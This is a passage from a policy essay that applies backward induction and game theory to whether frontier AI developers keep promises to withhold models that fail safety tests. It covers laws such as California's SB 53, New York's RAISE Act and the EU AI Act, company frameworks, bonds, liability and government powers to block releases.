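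It's doubtful that experience with backward reasoning makes people follow the theory in this game, because two experiments with chess players found very different results. In *Field Centipedes*, which tested highly ranked players, 69% of games ended at the first move, and all 26 grandmasters who had the chance stopped there. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, then tested 103 pairs of chess players at two American tournaments, with prizes that grew from $4 to $256. Only 3.9% of those games ended at the first move, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first stopped there.

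The same chess players also played a game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. Nearly 60% of the players found this solution, yet none of those who played it perfectly stopped at the first move of the centipede game. They could reason backward but evidently expected to earn more by passing, which is often sensible when the opponent is likely to pass too.

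Companies may follow the theory more closely than individuals do. In centipede game experiments, teams of three stopped significantly earlier than single players, though they did not follow the theory fully either. A company also has far more money at stake than a student in a laboratory, and it has lawyers and finance staff to work out the consequences.

Experience may matter more in games that resemble a series of releases. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) studied the prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. In each round, a player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players came to cooperate up to a certain round as long as the other did, and then stopped. Their behaviour over time was consistent with cooperation unravelling from the last round backwards, as backward induction predicts. But they did not behave this way at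 first, and how much they initially cooperated depended on the payoffs and the number of rounds.

These results weaken Selten's conclusion about a long series much more than they weaken the prediction for a single gate. In a systematic review, Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) found that people frequently cooperate in the centipede game except under extreme conditions, and a developer's audience may likewise keep trusting it for longer than the theory predicts. At the last gate, the developer has no later moves to predict and only compares 70 with 30. The nearest equivalent in the centipede game is the final turn, where a player who passes halves their own winnings. Nine of McKelvey and Palfrey's subjects passed there, so some people give up money when nobody is left to reward them for it, at least when the amount is a dollar or two.

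Rosenthal, who invented the centipede game, proposed a more cautious way to use backward induction. Players should assign a probability to each later choice and work backward from those probabilities instead of assuming perfect play. An audience can apply this to a developer's promise to withhold a model that fails its tests. If the audience loses as much from a broken promise as it gains from a kept one, it should believe the promise only if it thinks the developer is more than 50% likely to keep it.

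### Developers that value keeping their word

Some developers may be principled in fact. Their leaders may think it wrong to break a promise, or care about the people a dangerous model would harm. Backward induction can include such motives. If *V* is what keeping its word is worth to the developer for its own sake, in the same units as revenue, it keeps the promise if

*K* + *V* > *R* − *L* − *F*

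In the basic game without a penalty, *V* has to be above 40 for the developer to keep its promise. For the decisive model, with revenue of 180, *V* has to be above 120. A developer with a *V* of 60 would therefore keep its promise about every ordinary model but break it about the decisive one. Its leaders might not know this beforehand and might sincerely believe that the company keeps its word, because no earlier model would have tested that belief.

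*V* also depends on who makes the decision. A founder who would give up a fortune to keep a promise may retire, lose a board vote or hand the decision to someone else. If a principled leader has a 10% chance of losing control each year, the chance that they will still be in charge after five years is only about 59%. A promise about a distant model therefore depends on people the audience may not yet know.

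A principled developer has trouble proving that it is principled, because ordinary developers gain by imitating it as long as their reputation is worth more to them than what they would gain from a single breach. The principled developer could agree in advance to a penalty for breaking its promise. Because it intends to keep the promise, it would expect to be penalized only if wrongly accused. An ordinary developer might agree to the same penalty to win the audience's belief, but a large enough penalty would make it keep the promise too.

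## Laws and contracts that make breaking a promise costly

A penalty makes an ordinary developer keep its promise only if the penalty is large enough and the developer can't avoid it. In the release game, releasing a failed model that nobody can repair is worth 70 to the developer and restricting access to it is worth 30, so an expected penalty above 40 makes the developer restrict access.

A developer can avoid the penalty by changing the promise before it releases the model. If the lost goodwill lowers its payoff by 5, changing the promise and then releasing is worth 65 to the developer, however high the penalty for a breach. So a promise is only as strong as the smaller of the expected penalty for breaking it and the loss from changing it first.

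A notice period makes rewriting more costly. Suppose each week of waiting lowers the developer's payoff by 5, as in the Astra example, and a new version of the promise takes effect only after *n* weeks. Rewriting the promise and then releasing the model is worth at most 70 − 5*n*, which is less than 30 if *n* is above eight. Notice of more than eight weeks would therefore do as much as a penalty above 40, without any fine. (These figures are invented, like the others in the game, and leave out income from vetted users during the wait.)

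### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. But the developer chooses the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as flexible, with requirements that companies can fill in. California can therefore make a developer withhold a failed model only if its framework commits it to doing so, rather than just to considering it.

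California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. In the game, if full release would bring in $10 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion, or 4,000 violations at the maximum rate. The penalty section doesn't explain how to count violations, and Stelling and colleagues write that it is legally unclear what counts as one.

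The state may also fail to notice a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A lawsuit could still hurt a company far more than the fine, by exposing internal documents or alarming customers.

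A company may not need to rewrite a promise if it can settle what the promise means on the day of release. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much room a company has to do this. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without the safeguards against misbehaviour that OpenAI's framework required for a model with that level of cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

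A developer can also easily rewrite its framework. It has 30 days to publish a materially changed version with a justification, so it apparently could change a rule, release a model and explain the change up to a month later. Outsiders might notice sooner, because the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases the model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes the same duty and 30-day rule. The final text sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (New York State Senate, 2026). The attorney general enforces the act, which gives private citizens no right to sue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the original maximums were $10 million and $30 million. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that lawmakers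 also dropped a requirement to publish safety plans before releasing models.

New York goes further in three respects. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office can write further rules. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they operate in the state. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, so although the requirement resembles a licence, a company with a dangerous model can meet it as easily as any other.

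### The European rule against unacceptable risk

The European Union's approach comes closer to making release conditional on acceptable risk. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Code lists staged access, starting with vetted users, among the possible safeguards.

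The company still makes the judgement, but it has less freedom than in California. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers in advance, including at least one that its model has not reached, and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests. Before the model goes on sale, it must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. When it changes its framework, it must record how and why, and give the office the full text within five business days. The framework must remain at least state-of-the-art. A signatory can therefore loosen its criteria, but it can't delete the rule against proceeding when the risk is unacceptable.

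Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the fines are for breaching the Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, access models and order corrective measures.

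Full release brings in 100 in the release game, so a fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 3 for a company whose revenue all comes from one model. The fine exceeds 40 only if turnover is more than 13 times the revenue at stake. It therefore deters a conglomerate with a small AI business much more than an AI specialist. Fast growth weakens the fine further. If revenue has grown tenfold since the previous year, 3% of the old figure is only 0.3% of the new one.

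The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If Europe provides 25 of the 100 in revenue, losing that market and paying the fine reduces the value of releasing the failed model from 70 to 42. The developer still does better by selling the model everywhere else than by withholding it.

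### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI describes its legal duties and its voluntary promises in separate documents. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal obligations. This is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it keeps for the EU. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework would continue to cover practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

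In the legal document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. It uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The document's highest tier of cyber ability closely resembles the Critical threshold that Astra reached. For that tier, OpenAI makes approval for continued development depend on acceptable risk, but it doesn't repeat its promise to halt development. The document applies to released models and only in some cases to internal use. If OpenAI broke its promise to halt, California would therefore struggle to argue that the company had violated its official framework.

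The legal document is stronger in some ways. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also adds harmful manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

| | What the developer must do | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | How it can change the promise |
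|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Follow its published framework | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days |
| **RAISE Act, from 2027** | Follow its published framework | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days |
| **EU AI Act and Code** | Proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Tell the AI Office within five business days and stay state-of-the-art |
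| **OpenAI's legal framework** | Not deploy a model with unacceptable risk | The authorities above, under their own laws | As under those laws | Publish material changes within 30 days |
| **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** | Also halt development at Critical until it has specified standards | OpenAI | No set penalty | OpenAI decides |

None of the fines would reliably deter a company that depends on the model for most of its revenue. They are more likely to affect promises that the developer is almost willing to keep anyway, such as a promise to make the quick repair when it slightly underestimates the harm assumed in the game.

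### Why enforcement can lead to weaker promises

A developer that reasons backward knows, before it publishes a framework, that it may later be penalized for breaking its commitments. In the release game, the developer can promise to withhold a model that fails or make no such promise. As before, the model has a 0.4 chance of failing, being believed is worth 25 to the developer, and the audience believes the promise only if the developer would keep it.

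| Expected penalty for a breach | After a failed test | Total with the promise | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Releases | 48 | 48 |
| **10** | Releases and pays | 44 | 48 |
| **30** | Releases and pays | 36 | 48 |
| **50** | Withholds | 57 | 48 |

A small penalty gives the developer a reason to drop the promise, because the audience still doesn't believe it and the developer now pays for breaking it. With a penalty above 40, the promise becomes credible and the developer gains by making it. So modest fines can do more to weaken published promises than large ones. (A developer that expects to fail with a chance above 0.625 would still not make it.)

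The prediction depends on the audience being sceptical. If people mistakenly believe the promise, a developer facing a penalty of 10 expects a payoff of 69 if it makes the promise and 48 if it doesn't, so it makes a strong promise that it will not keep.

Some evidence suggests that this is happening. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a separate compliance framework, which Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its main policy, describes itself as voluntary and says the company will meet differing legal requirements through other documents. OpenAI published its legal framework three months after the Midas Project had used the Preparedness Framework to accuse the company of breaking the law. It put its lawyers in charge of updating the new text, and lawyers have good reason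 to be cautious in wording a promise they expect to defend in court.

But the companies may have innocent reasons for keeping their voluntary policies and legal compliance frameworks in separate documents. The laws define catastrophic risk differently than the companies do, and Europe requires material that California does not. Anthropic says much of its compliance framework grew out of practices it had followed for years. Both companies have also kept their voluntary policies instead of deleting everything the law doesn't require.

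SB 53 also doesn't seem to explain why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Karnofsky began pressing for that change in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the law. Before dropping the pledge, the company had already put its legal commitments in a separate document, so removing the pledge would have reduced its legal risk only a little.

The companies' lobbying is mixed evidence about whether they want to avoid enforceable duties. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Wu quotes its argument that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" under the law. That is accurate, but the law does little to stop a company from abandoning them openly. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and then called for it to go further in August 2026. The later position is hard to reconcile with wanting as few enforceable duties as possible, but an expert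 told Fortune that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by making it harder for others to compete.

The law has probably encouraged companies to separate the promises they might have to defend in court from more demanding ones, but there is little sign so far that it has made them abandon the more demanding promises. A voluntary policy can still create some legal risk. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that never meant to follow its policy could break this rule, while one that sincerely made a promise and later changed its mind probably would not.

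Lawmakers can counter the side effect by setting minimum content, as the EU Code partly does, instead of enforcing whatever a company chooses to write. Without such a minimum, competition may lower the standard. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory weakens its commitments, others have a market incentive to do the same.

### Approval inside the company

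Instead of a fine, a company can give the last decision to someone with different interests. Suppose that this person counts the full revenue of 100 but also a share *h* of the total expected harm of 300. They refuse to release the failed model if

100 − 300*h* < 30

which means *h* above about 23%. The developer in the game bears only a tenth of the harm, so an approver need not be a saint to choose differently, but they do have to care more than twice as much about outsiders as the company's finances would suggest.

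Board approval helps only if the board differs from management in this way. Directors who answer mainly to shareholders would make the same comparison as the executives, and they usually depend on the executives for information about the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

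The exception is that both bodies must approve the Risk Report when its case relies heavily on rivals' models. Extra scrutiny is sensible here because "others would do it anyway" is an easy excuse. But the requirement gives executives a reason to call the risk low in absolute terms, since they then need neither the argument nor the approval.

The trust can request outside reviews of these reports and, since April 2026, must approve the reviewers. But it has no stated veto over changes to the policy. The board approves changes "in consultation with" the trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. So on a single day, the board could approve a weaker rule and the company could publish it and release a model without breaking the policy. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

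This arrangement would be simple to strengthen. The board could require the trust's consent for any change that weakens a commitment, and delay such changes by more than eight weeks, or by whatever period would make waiting unattractive for the model. Changes that strengthen a commitment could still take effect immediately. The company would be less able to correct bad rules quickly, so it might need an emergency exception, with the trust deciding what counts as an emergency.

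Anthropic's policy also protects staff who report breaches, gives at least 200 employees the full Risk Reports, and provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures. These measures make a breach harder to hide, but they don't stop the release or change who approves it.

OpenAI presents material changes to its legal framework to a safety committee of its nonprofit foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Both receive the changes "for oversight", which does not require their consent. The company may publish the changes up to 30 days after making them, so outsiders can learn of a weaker rule later than they would at Anthropic.

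### Bonds, contracts and lawsuits

A developer that wants stronger protection than the law provides could deposit a bond. Suppose it gives 45 to a third party and loses the money if it releases a model that failed the test. Releasing a failed model is then worth 70 − 45 = 25, less than the 30 it gets from withholding the model, so it withholds. If tying up the money until the test costs 10% of its value, the developer's advantage over an unbound developer falls by 4.5, from 9 to 4.5.

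After a failed test, the developer would gain 40 by escaping its promise, and a holder that cares only about money might let it out for a modest sum, as Schelling warned. The holder should therefore be someone whom the release would hurt. A holder who expects to lose 50 from the release would want at least 50 to agree, which is more than the developer can gain. The developer could also promise a refund to thousands of customers, since it would then have to negotiate with all of them to escape.

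Such a contract also needs a precise definition of failure and someone other than the developer to apply it. Otherwise the bond would give the developer another reason to interpret a bad result as a pass.

A public official may be a suitable party to such an agreement because the official doesn't earn money from the release. KQED reports that OpenAI reached an agreement with California's attorney general as part of its restructuring as a for-profit company. This shows that a state can obtain commitments when a company needs its cooperation. Once a developer has what it wanted, it has less reason to offer new commitments.

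Liability to third parties raises the harm that the developer itself bears. In the game, that harm has to rise from 30 to more than 70, or from 10% to about 23% of the total. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates liability to victims. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, drew criticism because it would have created such liability, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Other laws, such as consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, can still apply to a company regardless of what it puts in its framework. State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in an August letter about the Hugging Face attack that the company might have violated such statutes.

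Even full liability would not stop a developer that underestimates the danger. If it had to pay for all the harm but expected only 60 in total, it would value release at 40 and go ahead, even though society expected to lose 200. Guerreiro and colleagues find the same problem with a tax on actual harm, because a developer bases its decision on the tax it expects to pay, and an optimistic one releases too readily. They therefore propose that a regulator decide whether to release.

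### Governments as gatekeepers

In Guerreiro and colleagues' proposal, the regulator either approves a system at once or requires a trial with a set number of users. After the trial, it either permits full release or withdraws the system. In their model, this produces the best result for society because the decision no longer depends on the developer's private beliefs. They point to more than 50 financial regulators that let firms test new products on a limited group of customers, and to pilot programmes for self-driving cars.

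The United States moved partway towards such a system in 2026 without a law that required it, as *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

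A power to withdraw models doesn't necessarily make a developer keep its promise. If the government blocks a failed model before anyone buys it, the developer can still offer restricted access for 30, so it loses nothing by trying. Suppose instead that withdrawal after release leaves it with only 10, because it has to refund customers and loses their trust. If the government forces withdrawal with chance *b*, releasing the model is worth

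70(1 − *b*) + 10*b* = 70 − 60*b*

and the developer withholds it voluntarily only if *b* is above two-thirds.

The chance of a block also has to depend on the test result. If the government is as likely to withdraw a safe model as a dangerous one, the risk of withdrawal reduces the value of both, and the developer gains less by making its model safe. Developers therefore need to know roughly what would lead to a block. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

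Congress may replace these improvised arrangements. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | What is distinctive about it |
|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act (Trahan)** | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
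| **MONITOR Act (Schiff)** | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act (discussion draft)** | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

The difference between requiring approval and allowing a block matters most when officials hesitate. Suppose they fail to act on half of all models. Under a power to block, half of the failed models reach the public. If society values the release of a failed model at −200 and restricted access at 30, the average loss is 0.4 × 0.5 × 230 = 46 per model. Under an approval requirement, inaction keeps half of the safe models in restricted access, for an average loss of 0.6 × 0.5 × 70 = 21. The approval requirement is better here, but the power to block would be better if the total harm from a failed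 model were below 175 instead of 300.

### Would the government carry out its threat?

A government with the final say over release may also have reasons to approve a model that failed its test. It may want the model for its armed forces, fear falling behind China, or worry about the value of AI companies' shares. Some of the harm may also fall abroad or after the next election. If the government counts the model's full benefits but only a fifth of the harm, it values release at 100 − 60 = 40 and restricted access at 30, so it allows the release. Like an approver inside the company, it refuses only if it counts more than about 23% of the harm.

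The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that the US government will act against a leading company at short notice, which makes a threat of a brief interruption credible. It is much weaker evidence that the government would keep a valuable model off the market for years, because the models were back after 19 days. As with OpenAI's short delays, a government that would hold firm and one that would soon give in could both have imposed such a brief interruption. The EU's power to restrict market access is newer, and to use it the Commission would have to deny European businesses a tool that their foreign competitors could use.

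A law can make a government's threat to block a release more credible by giving the decision to a regulator with a narrow mandate, stating which test results require a refusal, and making exceptions public. Requiring approval before release also helps, because officials who want to give in must sign their names to the release. But a legislature can amend the law, and a company with millions of waiting customers will find legislators who support it.

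If developers expect this, they will build models that they believe the government will feel unable to refuse, just as people build houses on a flood plain when they expect the government to protect them. A refusal before training is easier to sustain, because there is no finished product to lose and nobody relies on it yet. Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to allowing refusal before training, because it limits the growth of abilities, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.
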